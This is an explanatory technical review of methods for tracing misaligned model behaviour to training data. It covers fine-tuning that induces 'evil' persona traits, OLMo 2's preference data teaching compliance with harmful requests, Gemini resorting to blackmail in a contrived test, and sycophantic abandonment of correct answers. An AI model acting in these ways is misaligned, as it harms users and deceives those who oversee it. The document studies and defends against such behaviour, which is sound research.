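This is strong evidence that the score predicts what training on an example will do. The smaller dataset can't explain the benefit of filtering, because removing the same amount of data with GradSafe, a gradient method, lowered the success rate by only about 2 to 6 points. But after training on the filtered Dolly data, every model still answered about half or more of the harmful requests.

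It is less clear why the flagged examples are harmful. Zhang and colleagues observed that open-ended questions were more likely to weaken safety and that the responses tended to be longer. They did not test how much filtering by length alone would achieve.

A developer can also have a language model read a dataset and rate how strongly it pushes towards misbehaviour, as Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Forecasting*. They used their system to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat that had already passed a moderation filter. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the filtered data usually became less misaligned than models trained on the unfiltered data. But the results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of conversations at random, and the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The paper does not compare the system with projection.

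### From an influence function to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues show which assumptions turn an influence function into a projection. They begin with the activation of the trait on a test input x, which is the projection of its hidden state a(x) onto the trait direction:

f(x) = v · a(x)

The influence-function formula can estimate how any smooth function of the parameters would change if a training example z got more weight. Replacing the query's loss with f gives Concept Influence:

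I(z, v) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that more weight on z strengthens the trait. The sign convention is reversed when the query is a loss. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign from their formula for a trait, but the last steps of the derivation do not follow without it.

The first simplification replaces the Hessian, H, with the identity matrix. This leaves −∇f(x) · ∇L(z), a dot product of gradients, which ignores how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other training data. The gap between the gradient dot product and LoGRA on GPT-2 small showed that this omission can make a large difference.

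The chain rule then splits each gradient into two parts. Let J(x) be the table of rates at which the entries of x's hidden state change with each parameter. Let g be the gradient of z's loss with respect to z's own hidden state. For the parameters that affect this layer, ∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg. Parameters in later layers have no effect on f, so they drop out. The score is now

−vᵀ M g, where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ

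The cross-example kernel M describes how a change that training makes to z's hidden state carries over to x's. The second simplification replaces M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v · g.

A single linear layer shows what is lost by dropping M. There, M is the identity matrix multiplied by the dot product of the layer's inputs for x and z. Suppose −v · g is 1 for two training examples, but the dot product of their inputs with the test input is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. They score 0.9 and 0.1 with M, but both score 1 without it. The simplified score doesn't depend on the test input, so it ignores how well what the model learns from a training example transfers to the test question. In a deep network, M can also turn a change in one direction on z into a change in a different direction on x, which the simplified score misses.

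The third step replaces −g, the direction in which z's hidden state would have to move to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues treat this as roughly proportional to the hidden state for the training response minus the one for the model's own response:

−v · g ∝ v · [a(p, r) − a(p, r′)]

The right-hand side is the projection difference. This step is the loosest in the derivation. It would be exact if training minimised half the squared distance between the two hidden states, but training minimises a loss on tokens. The step discards that loss, and with it any information about how badly the model predicts the response.

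Dropping the model's own response leaves the dot product v · a(p, r), which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. This avoids generating a response to every training prompt, but it ignores what the model already does. The derivation shows that projection can approximate influence, but its four steps are too rough to guarantee a good approximation, so the approximation still needs to be tested by retraining.

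### Retraining on four misaligned datasets

Kowal and colleagues ran such tests on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each dataset was half good answers and half bad ones. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The good answer gives a total of 72, and the bad answer's total of 144 comes from doubling 48 instead of halving it.

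The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and had an LLM judge score the models' answers for evil and sycophancy. For the gradient methods, the queries were the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly. The researchers then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring training examples and retrained.

For the evil trait on Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples ranked most influential could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while the model trained on the selected examples scored about 10.

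Projection beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad training text itself sounds malicious. On the maths problems, plain projection sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. This is probably because a wrong sum doesn't sound evil, so its hidden state projects only weakly onto the evil direction, even though training on it makes the model more evil. That effect depends on how learning transfers from maths to other questions, which the derivation ignores when it drops M.

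The ranking of methods also depended on the trait and the model. For sycophancy on Qwen, the projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what the model already did helped. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction.

Projection is much faster. These are the times for scoring 1,000 training examples:

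| Method | Seconds | Needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain projection | 57 | Original model |
| Projection difference | 142 | Original model and its own responses |
| Influence function | 1,161 | Fine-tuned model, gradients and Hessian |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Fine-tuned model, gradients and Hessian |

At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with plain projection and more than 13 days with influence functions, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

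The summary of *Concept Influence* on its developers' website recommends projection when the training data is close to the behaviour of interest and gradients when the data is far from it. This advice is hard to apply when the cause of a behaviour is unknown. A developer who assumes that evil answers come from evil-sounding text would choose projection and could miss the maths problems.

### Choosing the safest part of a chat dataset

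Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OASST1, a real dataset of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a base model, on the English conversations. Its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, rose from 38 to 67, but its evil score also rose, from about 0.5 to 2.3.

They then ranked the conversations by each method and trained only on those ranked safest. Plain projection did best overall. The model trained on the 5% of conversations that projection ranked safest had an evil score of 0.8 and an MTBench score of 67, the same MTBench score as training on the full dataset.

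This is a good result for the method that takes the least compute, but the harm was small to begin with. Some of the improvement may come from using less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data. The toxic conversations were probably easy for projection to find, because toxic text, unlike wrong arithmetic, is close to the evil direction.

Developers can also use a trait direction without removing data. Preventative steering adds the trait direction to the model's hidden states during fine-tuning, so that the parameters need to change less to fit the bad examples. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* found that this kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of a model's training data. For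 broad, diffuse traits, removing the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than steering and two other methods that left the data in place.

### Which pretraining documents activate a misaligned persona

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already has, the character must come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the pretraining documents it came from. They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security data. Between 17% and 35% of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

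They first used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the misaligned models than in models fine-tuned on good answers from the same fields. They steered with about 30 candidates per model, and about a fifth of these made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest, which responds to attempts to make a chatbot "uncensored" or "evil", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time in Gemma 3 27B. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had this effect, so the results are causal evidence that the selected features control the behaviour.

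Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature on average, a method closely related to plain projection. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and domination, and sarcastic opinion posts. This correlational evidence shows which texts activate the features, but not which texts the models learned those features from. The models' pretraining data is not public, so the documents came from a different corpus, and the models may not have been trained on them.

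Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features, and 21 of the features became more active. This is causal evidence that further training on these documents can strengthen a feature, but it doesn't show how the feature first formed.

To find out whether the documents also cause misalignment, they selected 1,000 for each of three features and turned them into prompt-response pairs. In one version, the response was the human-written text with web clutter removed. In another, a language model wrote a new prompt and response, using the document only as inspiration. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training at the same learning rate.

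| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written text from selected documents | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| New pairs based on selected documents | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| New pairs based on random documents | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment, and it made 73% of answers incoherent on Gemma 2 and 32% on Gemma 3. The new pairs based on the same documents did cause misalignment, and more than pairs based on random documents did, so the content of the selected documents matters. But content alone was not enough. Either the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing also contributed, and the experiment doesn't show which.

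A filter that removes documents about villains from a pretraining corpus might therefore weaken these features, but nobody has tested this by pretraining a model without the documents, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do. The OLMo 3 results cast doubt on whether removing a few thousand documents would be enough. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working evil vector after 0.22% of pretraining, so a small sample of web text seems to contain enough to form one. The vector kept changing for the rest of pretraining, so later documents could still refine it.

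## Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to its preference data

Researchers had deliberately added most of the harmful fine-tuning data described so far. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour that arose unintentionally in the ordinary training of OLMo 2, the generation of the Allen Institute's open models before OLMo 3.

The behaviour appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled accepted and the other rejected. Training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from.

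### The behaviour and the data behind it

The Allen Institute published copies of OLMo 2 from before and after DPO. Below, the "old model" is the 7-billion-parameter version from just before DPO, and the "new model" is the one from just after.

Both models refuse a plain harmful request. If the request also includes a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, the old model usually still refuses but the new one often complies. On one such request, the new model complied in 95 of 100 attempts and the old model in none. Xiao and Aranguri measured the change in compliance on 120 requests of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 100 responses to each request and used GPT-5-mini as the LLM judge. Compliance also rose with more naturally worded requests, and the rise was larger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

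The harmful behaviour hardly showed up in standard safety tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the models, gives the 7-billion-parameter model an average safety score of 94.6 before DPO and 93.7 after. A developer looking only at that average would have had little reason to search the training data.

According to the technical report, the developers made the pairs by collecting responses from a pool of 20 language models and having GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The response with the highest average rating became the accepted one, and the developers drew the rejected one from the rest. Harmlessness was not among the criteria, so a response that complied with a harmful request and kept to the word limit could score well on helpfulness and instruction-following, where a refusal would score badly. This is a plausible origin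 for the behaviour, but confirming it would require rating the responses again with a criterion for harm and retraining the model.

### Comparing the change in the model with each training pair

The method extends persona vectors to preference pairs, and to behaviours that are not personality traits. As before, a(p, r) is the average hidden state for response r to prompt p, here read from layer 20 of the old model. The procedure is:

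1. Have a language model write 8,000 harmful requests, and add one to three formatting instructions to each from a pool of 12.
2. Have both models answer every request 100 times with the formatting instructions and 100 times without. Keep only the requests that draw harmful answers from the new model with the instructions present, and from neither model otherwise. This left 150 requests.
3. For each remaining request, compute a(p, new response) − a(p, old response). The average over the 150 requests is the behaviour vector, b.
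4. For each training pair, compute d = a(p, accepted response) − a(p, rejected response).
5. Rank the pairs by cos(b, d).

The vector d has the same form as the projection difference, but with the rejected response in place of the model's own. Subtracting removes much of what the two responses share, including their topic. It also makes the score depend on the labels, because swapping the accepted and rejected responses turns d into −d and reverses the sign of the cosine.

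Examples of refusal and compliance, which plain hidden-state similarity can confuse, therefore fall at opposite ends of the ranking. In the five highest-ranked pairs (cosines of 0.57 to 0.59), the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest (−0.57 to −0.63), the reverse was true.

Xiao and Aranguri checked the behaviour vector by adding it to the old model's hidden states. The model then gave more harmful responses to requests with formatting instructions, while its responses to similar requests without them hardly changed. So the vector controls this behaviour. They then used retraining to test whether the vector can also be used to find the data responsible.

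### Removing pairs and swapping their labels

They compared the ranking with two others. In the first, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both responses in every pair, and each pair's score was the accepted response's rating minus the rejected one's. The second used LESS, the gradient method, adapted to DPO. Its queries were the same 150 requests, each with a harmful response labelled accepted and a harmless one labelled rejected.

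After each change to the data, they repeated DPO from the old model and measured harmful responses to the 120 real requests. The full dataset had about 378,000 pairs. Every row of the table uses the behaviour vector except the last, which uses a variant of it.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 30,000 pairs removed | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
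| Labels swapped on the top 30,000 | 78% | The same, and a small drop on GSM8K maths problems |
| Four of the 20 response-writing models dropped | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

The falls are relative to a model retrained on the unmodified data. If that model gave harmful responses 20% of the time, a 63% fall would leave a rate of 7.4%. Removing pairs did not noticeably affect performance on GSM8K or on a test of instruction-following. The general pattern also held when the researchers attached two formatting instructions from a more varied pool, though they checked this on only ten requests.

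With 30,000 pairs removed, about 8% of the data, the behaviour vector did better than the LLM judge and LESS, and all three did better than random removal. At the smallest removal size tested, however, the judge and LESS did better than the vector. The pairs at the top of the vector's ranking were therefore not the most influential ones, and its advantage came from pairs further down. A developer who wants a short list to check by hand might do better with the judge or LESS.

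An LLM judge can recognise harmful text very well, but it wasn't the best method at every size. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes a similar case. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, a moderation classifier separated the two almost perfectly, and much better than EK-FAC influence scores did. Yet filtering by the EK-FAC scores changed the retrained model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by the classifier did. Harmful examples differ in how much they affect a model's behaviour, and a classifier that rates only their content can miss this.

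That work also helps explain why filtering worked so well on OLMo 2. When every training example was bad career advice, removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment only from about 45% to 40%, presumably because the remaining examples had much the same effect. In the OLMo 2 data, most pairs have nothing to do with harmful requests, so removing the flagged pairs leaves fewer that could produce the behaviour. Filtering may not usually work this well on real data, though. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that filtering often had very little effect on behaviours OLMo learned from its supervised fine-tuning data, the example responses it imitates before DPO.

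Xiao and Aranguri compared the vector with the judge and with gradients, but not with a search for stock refusal phrases in the rejected responses. Such a search might find many of the highest-ranked pairs without using hidden states, since only the rejected response refuses in those pairs.

The retraining tests may have used the 13-billion-parameter model's preference data on the 7-billion-parameter model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports 377,700 prompts for the larger model's data and 366,700 for the smaller model's, and the figure of 378,000 matches the larger set. The percentages would still be a fair comparison, because the baseline model trained on the same pairs, but the flagged pairs would not be exactly the ones that shaped the published model.

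### Whether the labels were wrong

Xiao and Aranguri take the 78% fall from swapping labels as a sign that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. But swapping would probably have beaten removal even if the original labels were correct. Suppose 100 pairs push a model towards compliance and 80 push it towards refusal, each with equal force, for a net push of 20 towards compliance. Removing ten of the 100 reduces the net push to 10. Swapping the labels of those ten instead leaves 90 pairs on each side, so the net push is zero.

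Reading the pairs gives better evidence. The highest-ranked ones reward compliance with requests that another model refused, and many of those requests are sexually explicit or demeaning. Others are for content that one developer might forbid and another allow, such as crude comedy mocking a public figure. One of the lowest-ranked pairs contains the opposite error, an accepted response that refuses to write a sarcastic review of a television programme.

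The ranking therefore sorts pairs by whether they favour complying or refusing, and the developer must still decide which label is right. Swapping 30,000 labels without reading them will also teach the model some unnecessary refusals, which is consistent with the slight rise in refusals of harmless requests.

The sources also pointed to a fault in how the pairs had been labelled, which the developers could fix by adding harmlessness to the rating criteria. Unlike deleting pairs, which repairs only one dataset, this would improve every later dataset made the same way.

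### Finding which models wrote the harmful responses

The dataset records which model wrote each response, so Xiao and Aranguri could also use the rankings to look for models that contributed more than their share. For each of the 20 models, they calculated what percentage of its accepted responses were in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response, accepted or rejected, from any of the four models with the highest percentages.

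They did this with four rankings: the behaviour vector, the toxicity judge, a judge that also considered instruction-following, and a variant of the behaviour vector. The variant keeps the 150 difference vectors separate and scores a pair by its highest cosine similarity with any of them, so a pair can rank highly by closely matching one instance of the behaviour. Each ranking produced a different set of four models. Dropping the variant's set was the most effective and led to the 84% fall.

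That figure is the best of four results, so it likely overstates the effect somewhat. Dropping four models' responses also removes far more data than the other changes. If all 20 models had written equal numbers of responses, about 37% of the pairs would include at least one response from the four, or roughly 140,000 pairs, compared with 30,000 for the other changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of response-writing models affects safety, but weaker evidence about which four cause the problem.

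*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found something similar in supervised fine-tuning. Having a different model write the responses to small sets of prompts stopped a Gemini model from confusing dates and from resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, but dropping those prompts did not. A developer who can identify a bad source of responses may therefore do better to replace its responses than to delete them.

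### The cost of building the vector

Once the behaviour vector exists, ranking the whole dataset takes about 12 hours on one H100 GPU, or $30. LESS took 128 GPU-hours, about $320, and the judge cost $500 in fees.

These figures exclude the search for the 150 requests. The search generated 100 responses with formatting instructions and 100 without, from each of two models, for each of 8,000 requests. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses, whereas the judge's ranking needed scores for only about 756,000. At the same price per response, scoring the search's responses would have cost roughly $2,100, not counting the computation needed to generate them.

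LESS used the same 150 requests, so it has the same extra cost. The toxicity judge doesn't need them, which probably makes it the cheapest of the three for investigating a single behaviour. The vector becomes better value if the developer already has enough examples of the behaviour or wants to use it to rank several datasets.

A larger obstacle is that the developer must already know what the behaviour is. Xiao and Aranguri had noticed the effect of formatting instructions while reading LMSYS-Chat-1M, so they could write requests to provoke it. Without that observation, they would have had no behaviour vector to rank the data with.

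### Clustering to find unknown behaviours

They also tried to remove this requirement by taking random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and computing a separate difference vector for each, again subtracting the old model's response from the new one's, instead of averaging over chosen requests. They computed the vectors for a random sample of training pairs as before, and made a table of the cosine between every prompt's vector and every pair's vector. They then put similar rows and columns next to each other using Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds the least variation within groups.

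Some of the resulting clusters were harmless, such as changes in formatting and longer replies to greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the old model refused and the new model answered. The matching training pairs rewarded compliance in one cluster but refusal in the other, where they should have taught the model the opposite of what it learned. A developer who saw only the pairs that rewarded refusal could easily have concluded that the data was safe.

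The clusters showed that compliance with harmful requests had increased, but not what triggered it, because they mixed requests that had formatting instructions with requests that didn't. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the original behaviour. Someone still has to read each cluster and work out what its members share. A rare behaviour may also be missing from the sample. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers it, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including such a prompt.

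Clustering also requires the new model's responses, so it can only find a behaviour after training. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire later used the preference data to predict behaviours before training. They used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 pairs made for OLMo 3, and described each response by its sparse-autoencoder features instead of its raw hidden states. They grouped features that tend to be active together, then looked for groups that were more active in accepted responses than in rejected ones, because DPO should strengthen those features.

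They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the changes for features across the whole dataset (an R² of 0.9), and 58% for changes tied to one kind of prompt. The test favoured the method because it used the same features to measure both the prediction and the outcome, on prompts from Dolci. But the method also predicted that DPO would weaken refusals of harmful requests, and separate safety benchmarks confirmed this.

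Some of the other findings would have been hard to anticipate. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes preference pairs that taught the model to add links, almost always invented, when asked about sensitive topics. Other pairs taught it to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Another group rewarded a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which developers are unlikely to have written a test for.

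This kind of tracing depends on access to the data. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) notes that Goodfire needed the individual accepted and rejected responses, the models saved between training stages and the training recipes. The developer of a closed model has all of these, but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

Finding the pairs did not always allow the behaviour to be removed. Bhalla and colleagues tried several interventions on four behaviours tied to particular prompts, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. They removed the fan-fiction pairs by searching for telltale text, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, which the model had been trained on before the preference pairs.

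## Behaviours that data filtering failed to remove from OLMo 3

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, 2026), a project supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, examines OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning. Unlike the fan fiction, the behaviours it describes survived filtering without any obvious source elsewhere in the training data.

Developers have good reason to want filtering to work on supervised fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The production models scored much the same as these versions on a range of safety tests, so the later stages of training seem to have changed their safety properties little. A developer who could filter the bad examples out of the fine-tuning data would therefore have fixed most of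 the problem.

### A reduced version of the fine-tuning

Repeating OLMo 3's full fine-tuning for every filter would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee scaled the process down. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, a stage of training on 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They then trained LoRA parameters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published fine-tuning set.

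On the test questions, 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable assistant replies, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published one.

Rosser and Lee chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
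- favouring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had an LLM judge score the answers. They then scored every training example in four ways:

| Method | What the score measures |
| --- | --- |
| Probe | Projection of the example's average hidden state onto a direction that separates strong displays of the behaviour from their opposites |
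| Activation difference | Whether fine-tuning shifted the model's hidden states on this example in the same direction as on questions that elicit the behaviour |
| EK-FAC | Estimated influence on outputs that show the behaviour |
| LLM judge | A rating from −5 to 5 by Gemini 3 Flash, which read the example |

The activation difference adapts Goodfire's method to data with no rejected responses. If h₀(x) is the average hidden state for example x before fine-tuning, h₁(x) is the one after, and v is the average shift on questions that elicit the behaviour, scaled to length 1, the score is

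v · [h₁(x) − h₀(x)]

This measures how the whole fine-tuning run changed the model's handling of x, not the effect of training on x itself. A document outside the training set could score just as high.

The judge's instructions were to ignore the topic and look for habits that could reinforce the behaviour indirectly, such as accepting a false premise without comment.

### The methods work on planted data

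Filtering could have failed because the scoring methods don't work, so Rosser and Lee also tested them on a behaviour with a known cause in the data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they then removed the half of the mixture that it scored highest.

| Half removed by | Risky financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
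| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation difference | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge did best, probably because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading. The probe did nearly as well and takes much less compute. EK-FAC barely beat random removal, although it removed more of the financial examples than the activation difference did. It may have missed the more harmful ones, or random variation between training runs may explain part of the gap.

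The control removes half the data, while the filters below remove a tenth or a quarter, which makes it easier than the main experiment in one important way. Even a perfect method limited to removing a tenth of this mixture would have left 4,800 risky examples among 10,800, probably enough to produce the behaviour anyway. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that when OLMo 3 was fine-tuned on bad career advice, a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced as much misalignment as all 5,900. So the control shows that the methods can recognise a planted cause, but not that a 10% filter would have removed it.

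### Removing up to a quarter of the data

On the seven real behaviours, removing the top 10% of examples by any method worked no better than removing a random 10%, except for refusal. Removing 25% rarely did better.

Most surprisingly, the retrained models used the phrase "your feelings are valid" as often as before. Only about 0.2% of the documents (50 of 25,000) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and only 1.2% contained the word "feeling". A 10% filter removes 2,500 documents, so it could have removed all of these and many more. Using keyword search to delete every document with the phrase would be a cleaner test of whether the behaviour depends on those documents.

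In the one case where filtering seemed to work, the model had also failed to become much of an assistant. Rosser and Lee removed the examples that the probe flagged for ethical frameworks, and the model cited such frameworks much less, but it scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours as well. In a longer test on both-sides answers, they removed more and more data, either in the judge's order or in random order. The behaviour declined at the same rate either way, so the test would have been misleading without the random control.

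For bold type, the researchers edited the training documents instead of deleting them. They removed only the double asterisks that mark bold text, and the share of answers with bold type did not fall.

This result is less secure than the others. A reader who attempted a quick replication reported in the comments that removing bold formatting from the right part of the data did help. There, the mid-trained model used bold in 69% of its answers when given the standard chat format, whereas Rosser and Lee had measured 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after. The reader cautioned that the test questions may have differed. But if 69% is right, most of the bold was there before fine-tuning, and no filter on the fine-tuning data could have removed it.

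Other features of the experiment limit how far it generalises. Rosser and Lee picked the behaviours by hand, and most concern style or opinion rather than harm. 100 questions per behaviour may be too few to detect a modest effect. The results of a small LoRA run on 1% of the data may also depend more on what the model had already learned than those of full fine-tuning would, because the model has less opportunity to learn anything new.

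### Influence spread thinly, or a character already present

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The behaviours may come from fine-tuning, with the influence spread so thinly over the data that removing any tenth of it would have little effect. Or the model may have learned an assistant character with these behaviours in mid-training, and fine-tuning only elicits it. In that case, almost any examples of an assistant at work would produce the behaviours.

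They tested this by fine-tuning the mid-trained model only on coding problems and, separately, only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the both-sides answers. Coding problems don't directly teach political views, so this result fits the second explanation well. It doesn't rule out the first, because the responses to coding problems might contain faint traces of the same habits.

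Rosser and Lee next tested the mid-trained model itself for the behaviours. This model often strays from the question, so it can score low on a behaviour simply because it doesn't answer. To make it more likely to answer like an assistant, they started its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its mid-training data. The table compares the results.

| Behaviour | After training on coding problems only | Mid-trained model started with "Okay" | Did filtering clearly beat random removal? |
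| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing and redirecting | No increase | No increase | Yes |
| Validating feelings | Smaller increase | Still well below the fine-tuned model | No |
| Bold type | Smaller increase | Still well below the fine-tuned model | No |
| The other four | Increase | Close to the fine-tuned model | No |

In a further test, the researchers cut off responses from the published model just before the behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It usually produced the behaviour too. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing requests, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

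The elicitation explanation has good support for at least four of the seven behaviours. It also explains why refusal was different. The mid-trained model did not refuse even when it answered like an assistant, and coding problems did not teach it to. Rosser and Lee then combined the coding problems with the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, and refusals returned. Adding those documents was enough to produce the behaviour, and removing them reduced it.

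Validating feelings is harder to explain, because the model learned it in fine-tuning but filters failed to remove it. The model may have learned to call feelings valid from many sympathetic replies that never use the word "valid", each of which would have had only a small influence.

Rosser and Lee also repeated parts of the experiment starting from a model that had been through pretraining but not mid-training. If mid-training supplies the assistant character, filtering should work better on this model, and training on coding problems alone should bring out fewer of the behaviours. Both predictions were partly confirmed. Filtering out 10% of the data reduced how much the model validated feelings by more than before, and the gap between training on coding problems and training on everything was wider. However, models that showed less of a behaviour were often generally worse assistants,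 so part of the improvement may be the same artefact as in the ethical-frameworks result. Even without mid-training, the model acquired most of the behaviours after four times as much fine-tuning.

### Why deleting examples can miss their influence

Deleting examples can have no effect even when they influenced the model, as with duplicate documents. Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini, in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, show this directly because they replaced responses as well as dropping them.

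The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data. With responses that a larger Gemini model had written, the result often doubted that the year was really 2026. With OLMo's original responses to the same prompts, it seldom did. The team then singled out the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date:

- Using Gemini's responses for these 734 and OLMo's for the rest produced the confusion.
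- Using OLMo's responses for these 734 and Gemini's for the rest removed it.
- Dropping the 734 prompts and using Gemini's responses for the rest left it almost unchanged.

Changing only the 734 responses switches the behaviour on or off, but a removal test would have suggested that they have no effect. When they are removed, the other Gemini responses seem to have the same effect, whereas replacing them gives the model direct examples of the alternative. The team found the same pattern with the 540 role-play prompts for blackmail in a contrived scenario.

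These results also count against elicitation as a general explanation. If fine-tuning had only elicited a character that Gemini learned in pretraining, Gemini should have shown the two traits regardless of which model wrote the fine-tuning responses. For Gemini, the traits came from those responses, and many different subsets of the responses could produce them. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts increased blackmail. In these prompts, one of the models had refused a request from a safety dataset.

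### Sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data

The clearest evidence of thinly spread influence comes from a later stage of OLMo 3's training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a model that gives up correct answers when the user objects. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after.

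In nearly half of the 260,000 pairs in Dolci, OLMo 3's preference data, the same two models wrote the responses. A large one, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted response, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected one. The idea is that a model can learn from the difference in quality without anyone judging individual responses. For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 chose among responses from 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained on different parts of this data:

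| Preference data used | Wrong switches |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% |
| Full dataset | 31.6% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| All 125,000 Qwen pairs | 38.1% |
| 10,000 random Qwen pairs | 14.3% |
| 50,000 random Qwen pairs | 27.3% |
| 75,000 random Qwen pairs | 31.1% |
| All Qwen pairs, labels swapped | 0.6% |

Nothing in the pairs looks like the cause. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and a search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of which has a sycophantic reply. An LLM judge rated about 6% of accepted responses, and about the same share of rejected ones, as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was accepted 10.6% of the time, so the labels mostly reward correcting the user.

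The source seems to be the difference between the two writers. Qwen3-32B switches to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers and compared each model's sycophancy with

ln(s_A / s_R)

where s_A is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the accepted responses and s_R the rate of the one that wrote the rejected responses. This ratio explained 76% of the variation (R² = 0.76).

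Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the ratio could just be a proxy for a difference in ability. The OLMo 2 family helps separate the two because its smaller model is more sycophantic than its larger one, at 46% against 27%. Training with the smaller model's responses as the accepted ones and the larger model's as the rejected ones gave a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, while swapping them gave 11.9%. The gap is small, but the higher rate came from accepting the more sycophantic model's responses, not the larger model's.

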